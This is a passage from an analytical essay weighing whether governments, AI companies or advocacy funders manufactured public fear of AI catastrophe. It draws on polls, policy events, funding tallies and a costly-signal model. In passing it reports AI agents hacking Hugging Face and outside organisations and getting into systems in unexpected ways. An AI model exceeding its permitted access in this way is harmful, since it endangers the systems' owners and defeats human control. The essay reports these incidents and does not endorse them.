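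These speeches came too late to have created the fear. A Monmouth poll had already found it in more than half of Americans in January 2023, and YouGov's figure was slightly lower just after the summit than in April. Governments may have made the fear more respectable, but nothing in these figures suggests that governments spread it.

### The American turn against the fear

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on the first day of his second term, in January 2025. Three weeks later Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He also suggested that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* collects these and similar remarks. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, complained that international efforts to govern AI kept up "a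 general atmosphere of fear". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, accusing Anthropic of fear-mongering. Sacks also blamed a well-funded "doomer industrial complex".

Bareis and colleagues argue that Vance's ties to the technology investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policymaking. Vance's speech in Paris is strong evidence against this.

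The administration had an interest in keeping the public calm about AI. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) quotes the plan's statement that the country was in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. A frightened public might demand rules that slowed the country down, or refuse to have data centres nearby. In February 2026 the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) announced that the United States rejected global governance of AI.

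This change of policy comes close to testing what happens when a sponsor withdraws. If the federal government had been sustaining the fear of extinction, the fear should have weakened once officials began to ridicule it. Instead, YouGov's figure fell while Biden's order was still in force and recovered after Trump had revoked it. Other events could explain both the fall and the recovery, and official hostility may have drawn attention to the subject. Still, the figures show that the fear could grow without the government's support.

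In the spring of 2026 some officials changed their minds. Anthropic had built a model, Mythos, so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software that the government considered it a risk to national security. According to Platformer, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, the White House opposed the company's plan to extend access from about 50 companies to 120. The White House also considered reviewing powerful models before their release, an idea its officials had mocked. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models.

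The government restricted a product that its own agencies wanted to use, which suggests that the concern was real. But the officials were worried about hackers and foreign states, and both worries make sense even if AI never escapes human control. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes the executive order that followed in June as a measure for innovation, cybersecurity and American leadership.

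The administration did not publicise the danger either. In September a group of advocates asked Trump to publish the voluntary framework under which the government reviews advanced models. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) shows that the process was confidential. Officials who wanted to frighten the public would have had strong reason to publicise it.

By late September AI systems had hacked outside organisations, and the heads of several leading laboratories had called for slower development. Trump disagreed, arguing that strict rules could let China overtake the United States, as Kitson (2026) reports in *Trump meets Anthropic CEO amid calls to slow down AI development*. The title of Constantin (2026), *Let's go and let's win*, comes from his summary of his position on AI.

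On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague ‘Morally Binding’ AI Deal* (2026) quotes him as also calling it "a form of protection". Three days later The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he would not cooperate with Beijing on AI safety.

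*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, describes the deadlines added to the accord on 3 December. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and an independent committee of its board should meet to review compliance. The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", as had just happened. At the same meeting, officials repeated their view that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

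Trump may well have gained from the accord, because it let him claim leadership on safety without passing a law. Any such gain came from calming a fear that others had raised. The sequence of events fits a government that reacted to incidents and industry pressure, not one that set out to alarm people.

### Whether a divided elite can engineer a panic

In 2023 governments mostly took up concerns that others had raised, but from 2025 they disagreed about them. Sunak and Guterres had treated loss of control as a serious possibility, while Vance treated the whole subject of AI risk as an obstacle. International statements varied just as much. The G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), from a meeting in North Carolina under the American presidency, opens with productivity, competitiveness and scientific progress. Advisers outside government disagreed too. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*,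 James Lewis, a security specialist at the Washington think tank CSIS, called the fear of extinction "nonsense with no basis in fact" and compared it to earlier panics about famine and overpopulation.

A split does not rule out the elite-engineered model. In Boise, if Gerassi was right, one circle of powerful men used a panic against another. A faction can do this if its opponents are unable or unwilling to contradict it, and in Boise the public did not know whom the campaign was aimed at. Sceptics of AI risk, however, have held some of the highest offices in the United States and have constantly contradicted the warnings. A faction of officials might still have deliberately exaggerated the risk, but it would have had little control over what the public heard.

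Nobody has produced a letter or memo in which Sunak, von der Leyen or Biden's advisers privately dismissed the danger they described in public. This is only weak evidence that they were sincere, because governments usually keep such papers closed for years. The British government, for example, normally releases its records after about 20 years.

The looser version of the model, which allows for sincere officials, is harder to dismiss, because Sunak's promise not to rush regulation and Trump's accord both left companies largely to police themselves. But Trump's administration preferred self-regulation both when it was ridiculing the fear and after it began to take some dangers seriously, so the fear probably did not produce the policy.

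The American record contains something closer to an engineered alarm, but it was aimed at the people who warn about AI. In the week before the accord, a memo by one of Trump's political advisers circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, report that the memo portrayed effective altruism as a fringe, cult-like movement that had "built the AI-doom pipeline", and placed Dario Amodei at its foundation. Amodei denies being a member. Sources told the reporters that, with midterm elections approaching, Trump's allies saw him as an easy foil. The memo offered a small and unfamiliar group to blame, and it might have diverted attention from the incidents themselves. It is unclear whether its author believed it.

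## AI companies as the source

Many critics blame the companies that build AI for the fear of AI catastrophe, though Trump's allies blamed a movement of philanthropists and philosophers. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement in 2023, and in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. The fear is decades older than these companies, but they could still have exaggerated it for their own benefit.

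### Elite or interest group

AI developers are in some ways an elite, because their owners are very rich and their chief executives meet presidents and prime ministers. In other ways they are an ordinary interest group, one industry among many that want favourable rules.

In the strict elite-engineered model, the companies' leaders know the danger is exaggerated, whereas in the interest-group model they probably believe their own warnings and also profit from them. Proof that Amodei is privately terrified would therefore refute the strict elite-engineered model but would be compatible with the interest-group model.

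Some critics of the industry accept that the fear is sincere. Karpf (2026) wrote in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* that the latest warnings from inside the laboratories were not just marketing and that the insiders believed them, but that this gave nobody else a reason to believe them.

The industry is also divided. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, runs a $3 billion AI company and is not worried, as Alexander notes. Nick Clegg, as Meta's president of global affairs, complained that speculation about the future was crowding out present problems. If alarm served every developer, they should all be expressing it. The interest-group model can explain the split, because companies in different positions want different rules. Meta was then giving its models away for others to modify, so strict controls would have hurt it more than they hurt companies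 that kept their models closed.

### The inverted panic

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) make the fullest academic version of the charge in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, which calls the AI panic "inverted". In Cohen's account, moral entrepreneurs and the authorities condemn a group of outsiders. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the main promoters of the AI panic are the chief executives, chief scientists and large investors of AI companies, and that the folk devil is an imaginary, all-powerful version of their own software. The same people ask for capital, subsidised energy and looser environmental rules so that they can build it before China does.

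They draw on *Policing the Crisis*, the study of the mugging panic. In their reading, talk of catastrophe hides conflicts over electricity, water, labour and copyright by turning them into technical puzzles about controlling a machine. One of their examples is from July 2026, when AI agents developed by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They think talk of "rogue" agents made a company's security failure look like an unpredictable quirk of the software.

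Luccioni and LaCroix's claim about who mainly promotes the fear does not fit its history. Academics and writers raised it first, and non-profit organisations drafted both of the 2023 letters. Of six alarming headlines that Luccioni and LaCroix quote, two name a company or its chief executive. This is weak evidence, since they chose the headlines to illustrate the fear rather than trace its source, but it does not suggest that companies are the main voices. The claim is more plausible if it means that executives now have the most influence. Luccioni and LaCroix also assume that the danger is inflated when they call the fear a "panic". Their argument that "AI" is too vague a term to describe one thing does not show how dangerous the most advanced systems are.

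Kayser-Bril makes the charge by comparing AI companies with other industries. AI executives, he writes, do something "radically new" by telling everyone that their product might wipe out civilisation. In December 1953, by contrast, the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the evidence against smoking and decided to call for more research. Other industries later copied them. Even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of disaster.

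Kayser-Bril takes this as a sign of a clever strategy. It could equally mean that the executives believe what they say, since companies that act only from self-interest have nearly always done the opposite. He doubts that there was a secret meeting. He thinks the executives probably noticed how well the story worked and pushed ahead with it, which is opportunism rather than an engineered panic.

He also points out that none of the executives who called for a pause in March 2023 observed it. This is a fair criticism of Musk, who signed the letter and then launched an AI company, but not of the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had not signed it.

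### The advertising argument

Critics give three accounts of what the companies gain. The simplest is that warnings serve as advertising. Calo (2023), a law professor, wrote in the magazine *Undark* that "Doomsaying is great marketing." He reasoned that if AI is powerful enough to end the human race, a business that does without it will fall behind. He thought most signatories of the extinction statement were sincere, so he was describing an incentive, not accusing them of fraud. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, add that such talk attracts investors and makes jobs at the companies sound important.

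As an explanation of why companies warn, the argument has four premises:

1. Customers and investors who hear that AI could be catastrophic conclude that it is powerful.
2. They buy or invest more as a result.
3. The extra money exceeds what the company loses through regulation, protest and mistrust.
4. The company's leaders expect this and issue warnings because of it.

The first premise is plausible for AI, though it would not be for tobacco. An AI system that could outwit its operators could presumably also write good software, whereas the harm a cigarette does is no evidence of its taste. Executives often present the danger and the promise together. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei complains that political institutions are too slow for the technology. He notes that AI models could hardly program four years earlier and now do most of the programming at the leading developers,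 which a reader could take as a warning or as a sales pitch.

There is little evidence that talk of extinction brings AI companies investment or customers. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) report that funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that talk of extinction caused the growth. They think ChatGPT attracted the money and the resulting boom made people worry more about extinction. Customers can also try a chatbot themselves, and they learn far more about its usefulness that way than from a prediction of doom.

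Nobody seems to have measured the costs and benefits in the third premise, and sales figures could not establish the fourth, which is a claim about motive. Luccioni and LaCroix treat hype and alarm as parts of one strategy, in which AI's promise attracts money and its danger justifies spending that money on safer systems. They may be right, but if praise of AI and fear of AI both count as marketing, it is hard to think of anything an executive could say about AI that would count against the theory.

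### The distraction argument

In another version, companies talk about extinction to draw attention away from the harm AI already does. Calo thought it would cost them much less to discuss a hypothetical threat than to deal with bias, surveillance or lost jobs. Kayser-Bril compares the talk of extinction to Musk's 2013 proposal for the hyperloop, a capsule-based transport system that existed only in theory. He says Musk promoted it to stop a planned high-speed railway in California.

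Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument in two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second is that anything with these effects distracts people from real harms today.

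Swoboda and colleagues find both premises largely unsupported. Executives were prominent in policy debates long before anyone discussed extinction by AI, and in the tobacco and energy industries they used their influence to play down risks. Companies still respond to present problems that embarrass them. In February 2024, for example, Google withdrew an image generator that had produced historically inaccurate pictures of people. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. On the second premise, attention to one danger of AI may draw attention to others. Swoboda and colleagues allow that some distraction is possible, because a regulator worried about extinction might give low priority to removing bias from training data.

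One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter and so has a stake in the answer. Their examples are also limited, because a governor who signs a law on deepfakes has evidently not forgotten about them, but might have signed a stricter one if nobody had been talking about extinction.

An experiment can deal with this problem by comparing people who have read about extinction with similar people who have not. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three such experiments online between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about present harms or five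 about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they differed only in content.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. These headlines did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which participants in every group thought more likely than extinction.

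In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the large number of hypotheses they were testing. When they repeated the question with more people in the third experiment, the rating rose by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. Judging from the reported p-value, a true fall of more than about 0.2 points would be hard to reconcile with that result. If reading about extinction distracts people from present harms at all, the effect on this measure is probably small.

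These experiments test whether reading a few headlines changes people's opinions within minutes. Critics worry mostly about editors, regulators and donors, who have limited space, time and money. There is less evidence about these groups, but it does not show a collapse of interest in present harms. In August 2023, a few months after that spring's burst of publicity about extinction, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, $1.33 million over three years. The foundation's 2021 grant to the group was $0.57 million over five years.

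Concern about present harms can serve companies too. When Clegg complained about speculation, he worked for a company that would have borne the cost of rules on advanced models. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press in September 2026 that a debate about existential risk was again pushing aside existing dangers, such as military AI that already helps to kill people. Both could be right about what the other side neglects.

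### The regulatory-capture argument

The most popular version of the charge is that frightened governments will write rules that protect the leading companies. When companies shape the rules meant to restrain them, it is called regulatory capture. The accusation comes from both left and right. Ahmadzai (*Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?*, 2026) accuses corporations of orchestrating a panic to obtain regulation that protects existing power. Petti (*The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe*, 2026), writing for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, thinks fear of superintelligence is making the industry more concentrated and less transparent. Stoller (*Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, 2026) considers regulatory capture a more immediate danger than the machines. Noah (*There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, 2026) wants regulation but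 does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

The argument also has four premises:

1. Warnings make governments more willing to regulate AI.
2. The leading companies are influential enough to shape the rules.
3. The rules they want would burden their rivals more than themselves.
4. They issue warnings in order to get those rules.

The first premise was true of Biden's government but much less so of Trump's. The second is fairly secure, since the companies negotiate directly with the White House and, under the September accord, will hire their own auditors. Most of the disagreement is about the third. Luccioni and LaCroix say that licences, thresholds based on computing power and expensive compliance procedures could keep out small developers and open-source projects, depending on how governments design the rules.

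A threshold can protect small developers. Biden's executive order required reports only on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a scale few companies could afford. The bill that Newsom vetoed applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, although on the capture theory they should have welcomed it. Anthropic gave it qualified support after amendments. In 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Senate to require licenses for powerful models, and then warned, as Calo points out, that OpenAI might leave Europe if the EU's rules were too burdensome. These positions are consistent with an industry that supports regulation in general but opposes most of the specific rules that others propose.

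The proposals in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, would have mixed effects on Anthropic. He wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside companies with roughly an employee's access, and government power to block dangerous models. He also suggests that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That rule would slow the leading developer most, because it has the strongest model. But large companies can more easily afford the evaluators, and limiting every company's pace helps the leader keep its lead. Amodei also wants to keep the export controls that deprive Chinese competitors of advanced chips.

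Even if the rules would help Anthropic, that would not establish the fourth premise. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers had both supported bans on selling alcohol on Sundays. The Baptists objected to drinking, and the bootleggers wanted less competition from legal sellers. An AI executive may have both moral and commercial motives, and may not know which is stronger.

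### Alexander's three replies

Alexander thinks all three versions are clearly false, for three reasons. One is that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. He cites the 2024 AI Impacts survey, whose respondents were mostly academics, and the warnings of Hinton and Bengio. He also lists people who kept warning about the risk after leaving AI companies. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

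This is good evidence that a salary from an AI company is not what makes people afraid. It is weaker evidence that outsiders are just as concerned, because Alexander gives no comparable figure for company employees. Hinton is also an awkward example of an independent expert, since he worked at Google until he resigned to speak freely. And a company can still exploit a fear that independent experts sincerely share.

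His second reply is that the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. He cites Amodei's 2013 discussion with Yudkowsky and an interview from 2017, when Amodei worked at OpenAI. In the interview, Amodei said he worked mainly on safety and hoped that rival organisations could cooperate as AI grew more powerful. That year Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed to OpenAI's executives that laboratories form a coalition to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race. According to Hedley, Greg Brockman, the company's president, kept returning to how they could raise more money and win.

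The early record is the strongest evidence against the strict elite-engineered model, at least for Amodei. In 2013, he could not have planned to use a warning to protect a company he would help found eight years later. Private evidence about Altman is consistent with this. In a 2015 email to Musk, made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI. He thought it almost certainly could not, and that someone other than Google should develop it first.

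An executive can sincerely believe in a danger for ten years and still choose when to emphasise it, and how strongly, according to what is most useful. Hedley's account also shows that people in the same company can have different motives. If Amodei was afraid and Brockman wanted to win, it makes little sense to ask whether OpenAI as a whole was sincere.

Alexander's third reply is that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". Frightening people about future AI would probably lead to more regulation of present AI, as Swoboda and colleagues argue. The warnings have also given Trump's allies a reason to attack Anthropic. But companies sometimes adopt bad strategies, and one that looks foolish in 2026 may have looked sensible in 2023, when governments were inviting executives to help write the rules. The consequences for the companies have also been modest so far, since the United States still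 has no general law on AI safety and the accord is voluntary. Alexander's point therefore makes a plot less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### What the companies did in 2026

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Signing was not very risky, since an employer can hardly dismiss so many people at once. But the letter is hard to explain as part of a plot by a few executives, unless they had persuaded their own technical staff of a danger they knew to be exaggerated.

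In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, days after an Anthropic employee had resigned in protest. Altman and Musk expressed similar worries. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, an Associated Press report, Burke (2026) asked what the companies stood to gain. Analysts and former government evaluators told her that the companies seemed to want public favour and a chance to set the rules for their own supervision. Both companies also needed capital before listing on the stock market. A spokesperson for Anthropic replied that it had been asking for regulation for years, and one for OpenAI said that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

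Anthropic warned of existential risks to humanity in the filing for its stock offering. This is ambiguous evidence, because the company may believe the warning, may think it will impress investors, or may be protecting itself from lawsuits. Companies list every serious risk they can think of in such filings because shareholders may sue over one they left out.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and called six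 weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how much difference it would make. He belongs to the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and wants a much longer pause. His estimates are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty. For the waiting periods, he assumed that developers apply them to every new model from now on.

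| Measure | Status | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Anthropic is doing it | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research | Anthropic is trying it | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90 day wait | Amodei proposes it as law | About 2 months; about 3.5–5 months |

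The six-week delay has so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues during it. Lifland thinks the figure of 2–3 days is slightly too low. That figure measures the benefit to the world, and the cost to Anthropic could be larger or smaller. If a competitor releases a better model in those weeks, Anthropic may lose customers. Otherwise, it may lose very little and gain a reputation for caution shortly before it sells shares.

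### What a costly signal would look like

Economists call an action a costly signal if it is too expensive for someone who is only pretending. Suppose that an action costs a company C and brings it B in publicity, investment and favourable rules. Suppose also that a leader who really fears catastrophe values the resulting reduction in risk at R. A cynical leader will act only if B is greater than C. A sincere one will act if B + R is greater than C. The action therefore tells the two apart only when

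B < C < B + R

For example, if B were $400 million and R were $800 million, both leaders would accept a delay that cost $300 million, only the sincere leader would accept one that cost $900 million, and neither would accept one that cost $2 billion. Of these three decisions, only the one about the $900 million delay would help us distinguish the sincere leader from the other.

Anthropic's six-week delay is a weak signal by this standard. Its cost is unknown, Anthropic's reputation could gain considerably, and a postponement of 2–3 days suggests that R is small. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission, but outsiders would need to see the company's accounts to judge this claim.

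Some critics would accept only a much larger sacrifice. Baker (2026), in *The Big Whine*, asks what we would think of a fertiliser company that announced that its product was a horrible carcinogen and kept selling it by the truckload. He argues that AI executives who believe their own warnings should close their companies. Closing the fertiliser company would take its carcinogen off the market, but an AI company that closes may lose its customers and staff to a less careful rival. In the terms of the formula, C would be enormous and R might be small, so even an executive who was terrified of AI could decide to carry on. Amodei reasons similarly, calling a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He says, however, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

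This reasoning is convenient for anyone who wants to keep building AI. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA* ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), objects that a plan in which the good companies race ahead to gain time for safety amounts to a nationalist plan to win. Someone at a leading company who thinks it is recklessly building something that could end the world would resign at once and tell journalists and governments why. If the head of such a company did this, the shock might lead governments to restrain the others, and R would then be much larger than Amodei's argument implies. Nobody knows how governments would react, so refusing to stop is not good evidence of insincerity.

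Some tests short of closure would be more informative. If a rival overtook Anthropic during a delay and Anthropic kept to the delay anyway, it would lose a lot, and the publicity would probably not make up for it. A company could also campaign, while it leads the market, for a law with heavy penalties that fall mainly on the market leader, and let outsiders see what its lobbyists say in private. The industry has instead spent money in elections on both sides of the argument over regulation. Individuals have sent clearer signals than companies, because an employee who gives up millions of dollars in shares to criticise an employer gets little of it back.

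The evaluators Anthropic has let in might eventually provide better evidence than any of these actions. If they have the same access as employees, they can hear whether the company's managers talk about the danger in private the way they do in public.

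## Advocacy groups and their funders as the source

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety organised the two letters that made fear of AI catastrophe front-page news. Both are non-profits funded by donations, like most organisations that campaign on the subject. This makes them the obvious candidates for the interest-group model. Some critics go further and say that a few rich donors paid to create the public's concern.

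### The groups and who pays them

Research institutes get some of the largest grants. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that try to evade it, received $36 million in November 2025 from Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until that month, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. FAR.AI, another technical institute, raised over $30 million in 2025. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), lists Coefficient and a fund that the leading AI companies set up among the main supporters.

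Other organisations place people where they can influence policy or news. The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays the salaries of technology advisers in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays reporters to work at Bloomberg, *Time*, NBC News and other outlets. Tarbell's donors include Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt (2026) writes that the Future of Life Institute also gave $500,000 to the Center for Humane Technology, partly for "messaging cohesion" among groups worried about existential risk.

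Protest groups are much poorer. Stop AI, whose members have blocked OpenAI's doors, had four full-time members in Oakland, California, and about 15 part-time volunteers nearby. Even Weiss-Blatt, a severe critic of the wider movement, calls it a loosely organised grassroots group.

Since 2025 campaigners have also paid people who make online videos. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley for about a dozen creators, who had to devote 60 per cent of their output to AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them.

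A few donors supply most of the money. The table gives estimates from the November 2026 update of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* by Manifund, a platform for small grants.

| Funder | Where its money comes from | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna | $409 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors whom it advises | $60 million | $200 million |
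| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee; Moskovitz joined him in 2026 | $35 million | $64 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | None | $250 million |
| Future of Life Institute | Large private donations | $7 million in published grants | No estimate |

Coefficient's figure for 2026 covers other catastrophic risks as well as AI. The 13 funders in Manifund's main table gave about $570 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Both totals count some money twice because funders give to one another, but Coefficient's public database leaves out some of its biggest grants, including one of $160 million.

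### The case that donors manufactured the concern

In November 2025 David Sacks wrote on X that Americans' distrust of AI was not organic and blamed "propaganda money" from what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks relied on Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk. She traced much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism, among them Moskovitz, Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. She concluded that the movement was top-down rather than grassroots.

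As evidence, Sacks cited a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 per cent in the United States. The two countries differ in so many ways, from press freedom to recent economic growth, that the gap is weak evidence of donors' influence. Pollsters also found distrust among Americans as early as 1987, before the donations. The poll measured general concern, and Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the fears "the billionaires talk about".

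The charge is better documented for Washington. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) reported for Politico that Open Philanthropy was paying, through Horizon, for more than a dozen fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators closest to the majority leader's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy had in effect created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows. It had also given $97 million to a technology think tank at Georgetown University and, in the spring of 2023, over $15 million to the think tank RAND for work on AI and biological risks.

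In April 2023 a RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, emailed several policy groups a plan for licensing advanced AI. He told the groups he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff and asked them to keep it off the public internet. That September he testified to a Senate subcommittee about existential risks, and Senator Mitt Romney said that his and other testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

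The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped write the Biden White House's blueprint for an AI bill of rights, complained to Bordelon that such influence was "all kind of hidden". Horizon's director replied that the organization did not select fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk or direct them to particular offices. However, Open Philanthropy had written in an August 2022 document that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but added that it valued ideological diversity. Supporters and critics agreed that the network had grown partly because Congress had too few staff who understood the technology.

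Bordelon's report is good evidence that one foundation affected which experts senators heard, and Romney's remark suggests that those experts influenced at least one senator's fears. The report is much weaker evidence about the public, since few voters meet a congressional adviser.

Some critics suspect the donors of a financial motive. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, accuses organisations that warn about AI of depending on Anthropic's allies. Moskovitz and Tallinn did invest early in Anthropic. Moskovitz told Bordelon that any returns would go to his philanthropic work. Manifund reports that in October 2026 Coefficient said it donates its equity in AI companies to a malaria charity by default, to keep its policy grants independent of any financial interest.

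This problem may grow. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. The Next Web points out that the organisations that scrutinise AI companies would then depend on the value of those companies. These organisations would have a financial reason to want the industry to prosper, the opposite of what one would expect from groups that profit from fear of it.

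### What the half-billion and the billion count

Two totals recur in this argument, and both come from Weiss-Blatt. In Techdirt's *2023*, her review of that year's news, she wrote that effective altruist organisations had put half a billion dollars into existential risk from AI since 2014. She left out spending on fairness, privacy, jobs and similar concerns. Her wording matches *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a tally that a supporter of the field posted online, so she probably took the total from there.

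The tally covers research meant to reduce risks from advanced AI. Its January 2025 update puts Open Philanthropy's spending at about $336 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's at $53 million, the FTX Future Fund's at $32 million and a smaller effective altruist fund's at $10 million. These add up to $431 million, close to Weiss-Blatt's total. Most of its example grants paid for research or training. The half-billion therefore went mainly to work on making AI safe, with some public advocacy included, rather than to a publicity campaign.

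Weiss-Blatt reached the larger total by adding a single donation. She explained in a post on X, preserved in the public bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, that the half-billion had left out $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, had given the institute that money in 2021. His gift makes up 57 per cent of the new total of about $1.17 billion. But this total combines the half-billion that funders paid out with a donation that one charity received and may keep for years.

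Buterin's $665 million gift is also hard to reconcile with Weiss-Blatt's claim, in the same 2023 review, that Elon Musk supplied nearly 90 per cent of the institute's funds. If Buterin's gift fell within the other 10 per cent, Musk would have had to give about $6 billion. The online tally lists one gift from Musk, of $10 million in 2015.

Both totals are now out of date. If Manifund's estimates are roughly right, funders will give more in 2026 alone than in all the years Weiss-Blatt covered combined.

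It is harder to say how much of the money pays for persuasion. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* sorts individual grants by purpose. It puts technical research at $24.6 million in 2023 and governance at $18.4 million, with governance up from $0.4 million in 2018. Even if all the governance money had gone to persuasion, technical research would have received more. Field-building is the largest category over the whole period, at $326 million out of about $764 million, but it includes big government programmes as well as courses, fellowships and new organisations.

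Some grants openly pay for advocacy. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, the foundation's own list of grants, includes $2.3 million for advocacy by a group called Global Shield, $5.4 million for an AI governance initiative at Oxford and $20,000 in prizes for a programming competition. A grant labeled "governance" may pay for a campaign or for a report on computer chips with few readers, so the label alone is not enough to tell whether the grant pays for advocacy.

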